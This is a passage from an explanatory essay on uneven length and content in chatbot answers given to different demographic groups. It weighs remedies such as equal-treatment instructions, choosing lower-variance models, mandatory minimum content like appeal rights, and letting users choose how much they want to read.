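Requiring equal length also ignores what people want, and a strict limit can push out useful facts, as disclaimers did in the explanations for non-white law school applicants. Instructions to treat everyone equally are risky too. Veldanda measured how much an explanation changed when the model had to justify the opposite decision. The instructions in that study did little to even out length, but they reduced the differences between people on this measure by 78% to 95%. The explanations may have become equally specific. Veldanda acknowledges that they may instead have become equally generic, which would not help people who wanted to know why they had been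 turned down.

Companies that want more even answer lengths without setting a fixed target can choose a model whose lengths vary less. In Veldanda's study, the average gap within a pair was 12.6 words for Llama 3.3, about a sixth of Qwen3's. Choosing such a model reduces random differences in length, but it doesn't remove a bias against a group.

Another remedy is to require certain content in every answer, whoever is asking. Answers about refused benefits, for example, would have to include the reason for the refusal, the right to appeal, the deadline and where to get free help. The chatbot could shorten everything else. At Milton, adding the notice about appeals would lengthen the average answer by 3.6 words for group A and 6.3 words for group B, which few readers would notice. It would also help the 12% of group A who weren't told about appeals, whereas a remedy that only closed the gap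 between groups might not.

Someone has to write these lists, update them and check that the chatbot follows them. A council can do this for its twenty most common questions, but nobody can do it for everything people ask a general chatbot. Lists also tend to grow, because a company may face complaints about leaving out a warning but rarely about including one. If every answer about ibuprofen listed every known side effect, readers might skip the one that mattered to them. The minimum should therefore cover only what most people in that situation would need and might not think to ask about.

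The third remedy is to ask users how much they want to read, either in a setting or in the conversation. This accommodates individual differences without guessing from sex or age. But it takes users more time, which adds up to over 800 hours across a million conversations if answering takes three seconds. It also works worst for people who don't know what a short answer would leave out, and it can't help job applicants unless the employer gives them a way to reply.

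Most chatbots should first give every user a minimum of content, then let users choose the length of the rest. Milton would tell everyone about the right to appeal and then offer to explain how an appeal works. An employer could require every rejection letter to name the unmet requirements, and compare lengths only as a quick check for letters that omit them. For unusual questions that no list of required content covers, the company would have to read samples of answers to different groups, which is slower and will miss rare omissions.
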